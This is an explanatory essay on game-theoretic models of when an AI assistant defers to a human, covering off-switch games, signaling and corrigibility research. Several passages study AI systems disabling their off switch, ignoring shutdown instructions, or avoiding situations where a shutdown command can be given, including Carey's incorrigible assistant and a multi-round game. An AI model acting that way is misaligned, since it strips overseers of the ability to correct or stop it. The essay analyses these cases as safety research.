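# What an AI's decision to ask for approval tells the human overseeing it

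## What a request for approval can tell a human

AI systems increasingly act on people's behalf. Coding agents edit and run software, warehouse robots lift stock off shelves, and personal assistants can place orders or unlock doors. Many such systems can pause before an action and leave the decision to a person. Designers usually value the pause because it lets the person stop an action before it does harm, but it can also inform her. If an assistant goes ahead with most actions and pauses before a few, a person who knows roughly when it pauses can work out what a pause implies.

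Suppose an assistant working on a company's customer database has a change ready to run. It can act alone (make the change without giving anyone a chance to stop it), drop the change, or defer (ask the human overseer and wait for her to approve or veto it). The assistant and the overseer each have what economists call *private information*, meaning information the other lacks. The assistant has read the database code, and the overseer knows whether last night's backup succeeded.

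### Bayes' rule applied to an ask

Say that 5% of the changes the assistant prepares would damage the data. Call these risky and the rest safe. The assistant runs checks that are good but imperfect: they flag 80% of the risky changes and 10% of the safe ones. It asks about every change that the checks flag and makes the others alone. Before she knows whether the assistant will ask, the human should put the chance that a given change is risky at 5%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance after a request:

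P(risky | ask) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

The top of the fraction is the share of all changes that are risky and lead to a request. The bottom is the share that lead to a request for whatever reason. The same sum is easier to follow in whole numbers, for 1,000 changes:

| | Risky | Safe | Total | Share that is risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks | 40 | 95 | 135 | 29.6% |
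| Assistant acts alone | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |
| All changes | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

A change that the AI asks about is therefore about six times as likely to cause damage as the average change. It is still more likely to be safe than not, since 95 of the 135 requests concern harmless changes.

The result depends on the ratio between the two rates of asking. The assistant is eight times as likely to ask about a risky change as about a safe one, so a request multiplies the odds of risk by eight, from 1:19 to 8:19. An assistant that asked about 8% of risky changes and 1% of safe ones would send far fewer requests, but each would raise the odds by the same factor. Asking about 80% of risky changes and 40% of safe ones would produce many more requests, and each would raise the probability of risk only to about 10%.

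The absence of a request is also evidence. When the assistant makes a change without asking, the probability that the change is risky falls from 5% to about 1.2%. If a request raises the probability, the absence of one must lower it, because the two revised probabilities, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the original 5%. The size of the drop depends on what share of risky changes the assistant asks about. If it asks about only 8% of risky changes and 1% of safe ones, the probability falls only to 4.7%. Even when the probability falls to 1.2%, the assistant makes ten risky changes without asking, a fifth of all risky changes, and the human has no opportunity to veto them. She can use the absence of a request only afterwards, for instance to decide which changes to inspect.

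In other settings, silence is a bad sign. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, cites a result of the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom about firms that can prove the quality of their products. Firms with good products have a reason to disclose their quality, so rational buyers assume the worst about a firm that discloses nothing. When an assistant asks for approval whenever it detects danger, its silence is instead a good sign.

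To interpret a request for approval, a human needs to know the assistant's *policy*, the rule that determines what it does for each thing it might observe. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which treats waiting as implicit communication, states this condition explicitly. A human who doesn't know whether the assistant asks about 10% or 80% of safe changes can't tell how much weight a request deserves.

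### Pooling and separating

An assistant that asks about every change asks about risky and safe ones at the same rate, so the ratio is one and the human's estimate stays at 5% after every request. The estimate also stays at 5% if the assistant never asks, or if it asks about a random third of its changes. Game theorists call this *pooling*, because an observer cannot tell the risky cases from the safe ones. At the opposite extreme, called *separating*, the assistant asks about every risky change and no safe one, so the human can tell with certainty whether a change is risky by whether the assistant asks.

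If an overseer requires an AI to ask for approval before every action, she keeps full control, but the fact that it asked tells her nothing about the particular action. She has to judge each action from what she can observe herself and from any explanation that comes with the request. An AI that never asks tells her just as little and leaves her no control.

When an assistant asks for approval under a fixed set of conditions, a request tells the human which conditions are still possible. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, rules out the conditions under which the assistant would not have asked and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. For example, suppose a change has a 90% chance of being harmless, a 6% chance of slowing the database and a 4% chance of destroying records, and the assistant asks only in the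 two harmful cases. A request then raises the probabilities of those cases to 60% and 40%, so the human knows that something is wrong but not how bad it is.

### From belief to decision

What the human should do depends on the consequences of the change as well as the probability that it is risky. Suppose a safe change is worth 1 to her, and a risky one is worth −1 if she has a backup to restore and −10 if she doesn't. At the initial 5% probability of risk, the expected value of approving is +0.90 with a backup and +0.45 without one, so she would approve either way. At the 30% that follows a request, the values are +0.41 and −2.26, so she should still approve if she has a backup but veto the change if she doesn't. The request therefore changes her decision only if she has no backup, and only she knows whether she has one.

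That rule is her *best response* to the assistant's policy, meaning the choice with the highest expected payoff for her given how the assistant behaves. To find the assistant's own best response, assume that each outcome is worth the same to both of them, which game theorists call a *common payoff*. They may still favor different actions because they have different evidence. If the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that a backup exists, then acting alone on a flagged change is worth −0.93 on average, dropping the change is worth 0, and asking is worth +0.20, because she will approve exactly when a backup makes approval worthwhile. So it should ask. Whether or not there is a backup, she would approve a change that the checks have not flagged, so a request would only take up her time.

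All this assumes that she takes the request into account. If she approves everything based on the original 5%, asking about a flagged change is no better than acting alone, and the assistant does better to drop the change. If the assistant never asks, she never learns what a request would have meant. Each policy is a best response to the other, but together they lose the benefit that asking could bring. Garber and colleagues therefore compare pairs of policies, one for each party, and look for the pair with the highest expected payoff.

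### Costly signals, cheap talk and deferring

Economists had a theory of how a better-informed party conveys what it knows long before anyone applied it to AI. In its best-known example, Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined workers whose productivity employers cannot observe, and assumed that education costs more productive workers less. If employers pay a high wage only to workers with a certain level of education, the productive workers get that education and the others find it too expensive. A degree then identifies the productive workers even if it has taught them nothing.

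This works because the costs differ. In Spence's numerical version, a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and any other worker 1, and a unit of education costs the less productive workers twice as much. Any requirement between one and two units then sorts the groups perfectly. If education cost everyone the same, all workers would respond to the wage in the same way, and employers would learn nothing from their education. If the requirement is too low (below half a unit, with groups of equal size), everybody may study, which is pooling again and makes the degree uninformative. Spence also noted that a worker need not think of himself as signaling. He studies because the wage is worth the cost, and the employer draws the inference. Likewise, an assistant may ask for approval merely because its programming or training leads it to, and the overseer can still draw an inference from the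 request.

Requests for approval differ from education in that an interruption is about equally burdensome whether the change is risky or safe. The benefit varies, because a veto is useful only if there is harm to prevent. An assistant that shares the human's payoff and takes into account the time she loses will therefore ask only in doubtful cases, which makes its requests informative.

Economists use *cheap talk* to mean messages that are free to send and do not themselves change anyone's payoff. These messages can still convey information, though less when the sender's and receiver's interests differ. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) describes a job applicant who knows her own ability and a firm with two openings, one demanding and one undemanding. If the undemanding job would bore her when her ability is high, and the demanding one would overwhelm her when it is low, she has no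 reason to lie, and the firm can believe her. Shared interests make her claim believable, as cost does in the education example. Spence's *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (2001) also remarks that signals are not very complicated when the parties have the same incentives.

People who share interests can communicate honestly, but the listener may still ignore the speaker. If the listener treats the words as noise, the speaker has no reason to make them accurate, and the listener then has no reason to start paying attention. Game theorists call this outcome babbling. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, presents it as the counterpart of pooling in games with costly signals. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling implausible between people who share a language and interests, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then consider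 whether the speaker has a motive to mislead. It is less clear that this argument extends to a bare request for approval such as "Proceed?", because its usual meaning contains no warning.

Unlike a degree or a message, deferring changes who decides. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes two designs for decision support. In "learning to defer", which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, the system allocates authority by deciding some cases itself and passing the rest to a human expert. In the design the paper develops, the human decides every case and the system allocates information by choosing what she sees.

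When an assistant asks for approval of only some actions, each request gives the human the decision on that action and tells her that it belongs to the group the assistant asks about. The assistant cannot send that warning without letting her veto the action, and it cannot hand over the decision without sending the warning, unless it hands over every decision. Any explanation that comes with the request, such as a note that the change rewrites 40,000 records, is cheap talk (in the game theory sense) added to the deferral, and it can inform the human even when the assistant asks about every change.

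### The questions behind the cases

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked why an assistant would let a human stop it when it knows nothing that she does not. Garber and colleagues gave the assistant private information. They used examples to examine when it should still wait, whether a better-informed human can receive fewer requests, and whether exchanging messages beforehand leads the assistant to defer more or less. The theory of cheap talk covers assistants whose interests differ from the human's. Tong's example is a warehouse robot that detects a hazard the operator cannot see, and it concerns whether a request will persuade her to stop when her own estimate favors going ahead. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, tested whether two language models, one of them in the human's role, can learn when to ask and when to oversee. Experiments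 with people provide evidence on whether humans draw the inference that Bayes' rule prescribes when they learn that a machine has deferred. Coding agents that ask permission provide evidence on how informative such requests remain in daily use.

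## The original off-switch game: deferring without private information

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working. They studied a game in which a human and a robot, here the assistant, face one proposed action.

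The assistant moves first. It can act alone (disabling the off switch is one way to do this), switch itself off, or tell the human what it proposes and wait. If it waits, she either lets the action go ahead or vetoes it by switching the assistant off. The action is worth some amount u to her, which may be negative, and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant's only aim is to do what is best for her, so the two have a common payoff:

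| Assistant's move | Payoff if she would approve | Payoff if she would veto |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | u | u |
| Defers | u | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

She knows u, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over the values u might take. She knows that distribution too. The game assumes the assistant doesn't know u because people generally cannot write down exactly what they want, so a designer cannot program u into the assistant.

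### Why deferring is never the worse choice

Suppose the human makes no mistakes: she approves the action if u is at least 0 and vetoes it otherwise. Deferring then yields u or 0, whichever is larger. Whatever u turns out to be, that is at least as much as acting alone would yield, and at least as much as the 0 from switching off. Since this holds for every value of u, it also holds on average:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

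Here E is the average over the assistant's probability distribution. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the assistant's best option without her. If the assistant thinks u could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better. It is better than acting alone because her veto prevents losses, and better than switching off because her approval lets the benefits through.

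*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for its user, and it considers any value to her between −40 and +60 equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the room is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the 40% of cases in which she vetoes a booking that would have been worth −20 on average.

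Asking is still better when the assistant is quite confident, but by a smaller margin. If the value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and +90, the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the room. Booking is then worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The human's answer is useful to the assistant because it depends on u. If she approved a random half of all proposals, her answers would carry no information about u. Asking about the first hotel would then be worth 5, and the assistant would do better to book the room without asking.

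### Why the request tells her nothing

In the database example, the request was informative because the assistant's checks had found something the human had not seen. The assistant in the off-switch game has no such checks. Its only information about the hotel's value is the distribution that both players know, so it makes the same choice whether the hotel is worth −40 or +60 to the human. It therefore asks about good and bad actions at the same rate, which is pooling. Even a better-informed assistant could not teach this human anything about the action's value, because she already knows u exactly.

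Information flows only from her to the assistant. The assistant can conclude that the hotel room is worth between 0 and 60 to her if she approves it, and less than 0 if she vetoes it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) likewise treats the human as the sender of a signal and the assistant as its receiver. In the paper's example, she tells the assistant which risotto recipe she prefers in each of several pairs, and the assistant estimates her tastes from these choices. It then makes a new recipe, keeps to the old one, or lets her decide. In this model she has no incentive to deceive the assistant, since it is trying to serve her.

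They also simulated 1,000 such games, with 30 comparisons in each and some random error in her choices. Assistants that tracked the uncertainty in their estimates sometimes deferred. One that kept only a single best estimate never did, because if she can make mistakes and the assistant has no doubts, consulting her can only make things worse.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that the human may also know facts about the world that the assistant lacks. That gives the assistant another reason to ask, but the human still learns nothing from being asked. For her to learn something, the assistant must have private information, which Garber and colleagues later added.

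### When the human makes mistakes

Now let the human choose wrongly with probability e, however much is at stake. In the first hotel example she then approves only a share 1 − e of the good bookings and lets through a share e of the bad ones:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 30 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 18 − 26e

Booking is worth 10, so asking is better as long as e is below 8/26, or about 31%. This threshold depends heavily on how unsure the assistant is. In the second example, where the assistant is 90% sure, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, and Neth calculates that an error rate of about 1.2% is enough to make booking without asking better.

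Mistakes do less damage if they mostly affect unimportant decisions, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed they do. In their model, the chance that she approves an action rises smoothly with u, from near 0 for terrible actions to near 1 for excellent ones, and is one half when u is 0. Suppose that in the first hotel example she approves a room worth 20 about 88% of the time and a room worth −20 about 12% of the time. She then errs on about 14% of proposals overall, and asking is worth 16.5. If the same number of mistakes were spread evenly across important and unimportant decisions, asking would be worth 14.4.

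For an assistant whose belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived the advantage of deferring over the best alternative:

Δ = σ² × (average slope of her approval curve) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the assistant)

"Overrules" here means that she decides against the assistant's best guess. The subtracted term is the loss her overrulings would cause if they came at random, and the other term is the gain from their dependence on u. If the assistant is almost certain, σ² is close to 0 and there is little gain to offset her errors. The paper's example is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

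Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that normal distributions and smooth approval curves are often unrealistic. They allowed the assistant to have any belief about the action's value and the human to make any pattern of errors. They showed that the assistant's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's probability of deciding correctly in each case.

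The formula separates two kinds of mistake. In the first hotel example, let x be the share of bad bookings that the human approves and y the share of good ones that she vetoes. Asking beats booking when 8 × (1 − x) is greater than 18 × y. If she approves everything (x = 1, y = 0), asking is exactly as good as booking, so leniency alone never gives the assistant a reason to bypass her. But if she stops every bad booking and also vetoes more than 44% of the good ones, the assistant does better to book without her. Only wrongful vetoes can give it a reason to bypass her here, because booking looks good on average. If booking looked bad on average, the assistant's alternative to asking would be to switch itself off, and wrongful approvals, rather than wrongful vetoes, could make asking the worse choice.

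To fit a fallible human into game theory, Wängberg and colleagues describe her as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. With only two options, any mistake means picking the worse one, so this description gives the correct probabilities whatever the cause of the error, and the calculation needs only those. Benavoli and colleagues find the description counterintuitive, and it is odd as psychology. They also say that the assistant in this version never learns her preferences.

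Neth raises a deeper difficulty, which is that deferring, unlike merely gathering information, obliges the assistant to do what she says. In the original game this makes no difference, because an assistant that trusts her answer would follow it anyway. It does matter if 2% of her answers are misleading, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or she is deceiving herself. In the second hotel example, asking is then worth 39.7 and booking 40. Asking is worth less here only because the assistant must obey her answer. If it could hear her answer and still decide for itself, it would book the room even after a veto. The veto cuts the probability that she wants the room from 90% to about 16%, but a good room is worth 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5, so booking is still worth about +2.8.

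One reply is that an assistant with good grounds for distrusting an answer should overrule it. Neth agrees if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because it seemed to save designers from having to specify human values correctly in advance, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those values is presumably just as hard. Another reply is that such cases may be rare. Neth answers that people often give misleading signals and that even one irreversible action may be too many. The theorem about free information also may not hold for an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst outcome or is unsure whether it will revise its beliefs correctly.

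### An assistant with the wrong model of her values

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the initial beliefs are wrong. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the family of games that includes the off-switch game. In these games, a machine serves a human whose goals it has to infer. A machine is *corrigible* if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down.

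In Carey's example, the assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. Only the human knows which case she is in. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has put a minus sign in the wrong place, so that the assistant values the risky action at 2 or +54. An assistant with this error prefers the risky action in both cases and takes it whatever she says. This leads to the −50 outcome one time in twenty, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever instructions she gives.

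Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty assistant sees no reason to follow it. The theorem doesn't protect the human here because it averages over the assistant's own beliefs, and an assistant that is sure, even wrongly, that the action is good expects to gain nothing from a veto.

Carey then supposes that programmers force the assistant to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action and shut down any assistant that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This works until the assistant finds a way to avoid situations in which she can give the command. Rewarding it heavily for shutting down makes the working version shut down too, so nothing useful gets done. If the reward exactly equals what it would have expected from carrying on, its choice depends on whether avoiding the button happens to bring a small benefit or a small disadvantage.

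Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an assistant should obey for a trial period, check how well its model predicts the human's orders, and defer permanently if it predicts them poorly. Carey's counterexample is an assistant that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial and then carries out the bad action every time. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program is faulty.

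Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the problem of wrong models to future work. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, commented in a later discussion that, to the best of his knowledge, they never believed they had solved Carey's problem, and that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. His comment is fair to the theorem, which is correct on its assumptions, but it doesn't answer Carey's practical point, because people need an off switch most when something else in the system has gone wrong.

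Designers could try to compensate for possible errors by making the assistant less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this with an assistant that receives a noisy hint about what a customer wants. If the designer makes the assistant treat the hint as less reliable than it is, the assistant has a stronger incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it produces less value for the customer. The customer gets the most value when the assistant's uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss is greater when the assistant has many actions to choose from, because it also needs the hint to choose which one to propose.

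### When asking has a cost

The original game ignores the burden that answering places on the human. If that burden is c, asking about the first hotel is worth 18 − c, and the assistant should ask only if c is less than 8. In the second example, the limit is 0.5. If she also errs 10% of the time, asking about the first hotel is worth 15.4 before subtracting c, and the limit falls from 8 to 5.4. Benavoli and colleagues show that if messages impose any burden at all, an assistant that is certain of her preferences never defers, even if she makes no mistakes.

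In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a household robot that, before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion, asks whether it should switch itself off. This robot would do little harm but would be practically useless, so the best assistant will sometimes act without asking, even when it isn't certain the action is good. In the original game, this counts as a failure to defer, although the assistant would still stop if the human told it to. Gleave thinks it is more desirable for the assistant to ask only when it is in real doubt, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

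A cost also makes the assistant selective about when it asks. If an answer costs 2, the assistant asks about the first hotel but books the second without asking. The human in the off-switch game still learns nothing from these requests, because she already knows the assistant's beliefs and the value of both rooms.

Freedman and Gleave point out that an assistant can reduce the human's errors by asking about one small step at a time, because people judge single steps more reliably than long, complicated plans, but it then has to ask far more often. A commenter on their post doubted that small steps are always easier to judge, since nobody could assess an action as small as sending one bit over the internet. The commenter also argued that human mistakes matter less than the assistant's misunderstanding of them. In the first hotel example, suppose the human errs 5% of the time but the assistant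 thinks she errs 40% of the time. It will book without asking, for a value of 10, when asking would have been worth 16.7. Freedman agreed that wrong models of people are a severe problem and favored methods that still work when the model is wrong.

Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds. Suppose it has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The assistant proposes the bad action first and the human tells it to shut down. In a single-round game it would obey, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing for now and propose the other action next, so it ignores the instruction. This happens because the human has only one way to refuse, whether she means "not this action" or "stop altogether". Freedman and Gleave therefore give her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the assistant on. If she chooses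 shutdown when she could have said "wait", the assistant can conclude that no other action is worth proposing, so it no longer has a reason to stay on.

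## The file deletion game: deferring as a one-bit message

In the original off-switch game, the assistant knew nothing that the human did not, so its requests could not teach her anything. Garber and colleagues removed this restriction in the *partially observable off-switch game*, which they presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025. Each party may now know something that the other does not, and there may be facts that neither knows. The game has one round:

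1. Chance selects a *state*, meaning a full description of the facts that matter.
2. The human and the assistant each make a private observation, which may reveal part of the state, exactly or with some error.
3. The assistant acts alone, switches itself off or defers.
4. If the assistant has deferred, the human approves or vetoes the action.

Both parties then receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and whether the action went ahead. Who made the decision doesn't affect the payoff, so asking does not itself reduce it. The game leaves out the burden of answering, which gave the assistant a reason to book some hotel rooms without asking. Both parties know the rules, the payoffs and the probability of each state.

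Garber and colleagues look for the *optimal policy pair*, the rules for the assistant and the human that together give the highest expected payoff. They prove that randomizing cannot improve on the best fixed rules, so they need to consider only policies that assign one move to each observation.

### Two versions and two kinds of code

In the paper's main example, the File Deletion Game, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. She knows which, but the assistant does not. The assistant has a piece of code for the job, which works on only one of the versions: legacy code works on 1.0 and modern code on 2.0. The assistant has inspected the code and knows its type, but she does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

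| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer running version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete the files. Success is worth more on version 2.0 because the system is faster. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always defers. The human must then decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she vetoes it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she approves. The code runs in two of the four states, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

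The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. When asked, the human still vetoes on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, but legacy code now runs on both versions. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

With two kinds of code and three moves, the assistant has nine possible policies. If the human gives her best reply to each, they earn:

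| | Modern: acts alone | Modern: defers | Modern: switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy: acts alone | 0.50 | **1.75** | 0.50 |
| Legacy: defers | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Legacy: switches off | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

An assistant that never consults the human earns at most 0.50, and a human who makes every decision herself earns 1.00. If they divide the decisions between them, they earn 1.75. If they could pool all they know, they would earn 2.00, because they would also avoid running legacy code on version 2.0.

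The best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though asking carries no penalty and the human is perfectly rational. This could not happen in the original game.

### The rule on expected vetoes

The assistant's choice follows from a comparison between deferring and acting alone. Both lead to the same result whenever the human would approve, so they differ only when she would veto. Write v for the value of the action compared with not taking it. Then, given what the assistant has seen:

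value of deferring − value of acting alone = −P(veto) × E[v | veto]

E[v | veto] is the average value of the action in the cases the human would veto. If it is negative, her vetoes prevent losses on average, and the assistant should not bypass her. If it is positive, her vetoes would lose value on average, and acting alone is better than deferring.

Deferring and switching off differ only when she would approve:

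value of deferring − value of switching off = P(approve) × E[v | approve]

The assistant should therefore defer if the cases she would veto are bad on average and the cases she would approve are good on average. If either condition fails, it picks the better of acting and switching off.

In the File Deletion Game, she vetoes on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the assistant considers the two versions equally likely. Its options are worth:

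| | Acting alone | Deferring | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy code | +1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Modern code | 0 | +2.5 | 0 |

When the code is legacy, she would give the wrong answer on both versions, vetoing it on version 1.0, where it is worth +3, and approving it on version 2.0, where it is worth −1. Deferring is therefore worse than switching off, and acting alone is better than either. When the code is modern, she would answer correctly, vetoing a crash worth −5 and approving a success worth +5.

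Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already made both comparisons in the original game, but in that game a veto was harmful only if the human made an error. In the file deletion game, the human reasons perfectly and would still veto good legacy code on version 1.0, because she cannot tell it from modern code.

### What she learns from a request

Garber and colleagues interpret deferring as implicit communication. If the human knows that the assistant runs legacy code without asking, she can infer from a request that the code is modern. Her probability that it is modern rises from one half to one, which game theorists call complete separation, as opposed to pooling. The request therefore conveys exactly one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

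An assistant that could recognize a hundred kinds of code would still have only this one yes-or-no signal.

In the database example from the opening section, a request was always bad news, because the assistant asked about changes that looked risky. In the File Deletion Game, whether a request is good or bad news depends on which version the human has. Learning that the code is modern lowers the expected value of running it from −1 to −5 on version 1.0, but raises it from +2 to +5 on version 2.0. The assistant does not know which version she has, so it cannot tell which kind of news its request is.

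A designer may prefer an assistant that always asks. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, constructs one using an adapted version of the game. The assistant pursues five goals, including truthfulness and ordinary usefulness, but gives deference so much weight that the other four combined can never outweigh it. It therefore defers whatever it has observed. Nayebi points out that deferring conveys information in Garber and colleagues' game, and an assistant that always defers loses this way of communicating. In the File Deletion Game it would earn 1 instead of 7/4, unless it also described the code to the human in words, as Nayebi's version allows.

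In exchange, the human can veto every action, which is valuable if the model's payoffs are wrong or incomplete. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants, so the policy pair that maximizes it is not always desirable. Under the 7/4 policy, the human cannot stop legacy code from running on version 2.0, and the model counts this as a loss of only 1. If the failed run also did damage that the designer had not thought of, the human could not prevent that either.

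### A human who ignores the signal

To find out whether the human needs the information in a request, Garber and colleagues consider a human who ignores the fact that the assistant has asked. She approves the action if her own observation makes it look better than doing nothing. They call her "A-unaware", where A stands for the assistant. Tong later used a similar "myopic" human in the warehouse example.

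In the File Deletion Game, the human can ignore the signal in the assistant's request without lowering the payoff. If she judges by the version number alone, she vetoes on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, which is also what she would do if she knew that the code was modern. The pair still earns 7/4. A request changes her beliefs considerably, but it doesn't change what she decides. The whole gain over always deferring comes from the assistant running legacy code without asking. That is worth +1, compared with −0.5 if it defers, and half of all code is legacy, so the gain is 3/4.

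Garber and colleagues' appendix contains another game in which she does need the information. They adapted it from Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, a study of how players with a common interest benefit from different kinds of private information. The human sees one number and the assistant sees another. Each number is 1 or 2, and all four combinations are equally likely. The action is worth +2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match:

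| | Assistant sees 1 | Assistant sees 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human sees 1 | −1 | +2 |
| Human sees 2 | +2 | −1 |

In an optimal policy pair, the assistant acts alone when it sees 1 and defers when it sees 2, so the human can infer from a request that the assistant's number is 2. She approves if her own number is 1 and vetoes if it is 2. The action goes ahead unless both numbers are 2, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3/4.

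To a human who ignores the signal, the action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1, whatever her own number is. Its expected value is +0.5, so she always approves. Deferring to her then has the same result as acting alone, and the pair earns an average of (−1 + 2 + 2 − 1)/4 = 1/2. Garber and colleagues give only the 3/4 figure. The 1/2 comes from applying their definition of this human to their example.

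The pair can also get stuck at 1/2 when the human is willing to learn. If the assistant always asks and she always approves, neither can gain by changing policy alone, which is the babbling outcome described earlier. This can't happen in the File Deletion Game, because an assistant that always asks can gain by running legacy code without asking.

The game with two numbers has one other optimal policy pair, which reverses the roles of 1 and 2. The assistant acts alone when it sees 2 and defers when it sees 1, and the human approves only if she sees 2. This pair also earns 3/4. But if the assistant takes its policy from one pair and the human takes hers from the other, she approves exactly the requests that she should veto, and they earn 0 on average. This is worse than if she ignored the signal, which would earn them 1/2.

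Whether a request can change the human's decision also depends on how common each kind of code is. Suppose that only a quarter of the code in the File Deletion Game is modern. Running the code is then worth +1 on average on version 1.0 and +0.5 on version 2.0, so a human who ignores the signal and considers only the version approves everything, and the pair earns an average of 0.75. A human who understands the signal vetoes modern code on version 1.0, which raises the average to 1.375. When the dangerous kind of code is rare, her own estimate favors approval, and only the request gives her a reason to veto.

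Garber and colleagues place a human who ignores the signal at level 1 on a scale that economists use to describe how far people think ahead in games. A level-0 player moves at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 player, and so on. A level-1 human ignores requests because a request from an assistant that moved at random would mean nothing. She would need to be at level 3 to learn from a request, since a level-1 assistant expects random answers and has no reason to ask, while a level-2 assistant asks selectively. The paper cites experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand mostly reasoned at level 1 or 2, which suggests that a human who ignores the signal is realistic.

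That is only a weak reason to expect people to miss the signal. The experiments used abstract games, and an overseer who already knows the assistant's policy doesn't have to work it out through layers of reasoning.

### When one party knows everything the other knows

The assistant has to choose its requests carefully in these games because each party knows something useful that the other does not. If only one of them has such knowledge, that party can take every decision. Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observations *redundant* if, once someone knows what the human has seen, learning what the assistant has seen would reveal nothing more about the state. They define redundancy for the human's observations in the same way. They then prove that:

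- if the assistant's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always defers;
- if the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which it never defers.

For example, if the human could see both the type of code and the version, the assistant could always defer and she would approve exactly the code that works, for an expected payoff of 2. The assistant could get the same payoff without her if it could see both. An observation is also redundant if it is an unreliable copy of what the other player sees. Suppose the assistant's only evidence about the computer is a log file that sometimes misreports the version. If the human can see the true version, the log adds nothing to what she knows.

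The proof for a redundant human is simplest when the assistant can work out exactly what she has seen. It can then predict her answer, so instead of asking, it acts whenever she would have approved and switches itself off whenever she would have vetoed. The outcome in every state is the same as if it had asked.

The proof for a redundant assistant starts with a case where the assistant also sees the human's observation. The human then knows everything the assistant knows, so it can always defer without loss. Taking the extra observation away cannot raise the best possible payoff. It also does not lower the payoff from always deferring, because an assistant that always defers does not use what it sees. Always deferring is therefore optimal without the extra observation too.

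The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is a special case in which the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't. The new result shows that the human doesn't need to know the action's value. Even if neither party knows whether the disk is about to fail, for example, the assistant can always defer as long as it has no relevant evidence that she lacks. An assistant that has read code she hasn't read does not meet this condition. Between the two extremes, the assistant can defer less as the human learns more.

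The result for a redundant human is that the assistant never needs to ask, but this doesn't settle whether it may. Suppose the assistant sees both the version and the code. It could ask before running any code that works and switch itself off otherwise. A request would then mean that the code is safe to run, so a human who knew this policy would approve every request, and the payoff would still be 2. Asking is harmless here only if she understands why the assistant asks. If she ignored the signal, she would veto good legacy code on version 1.0, and the payoff would fall to 5/4.

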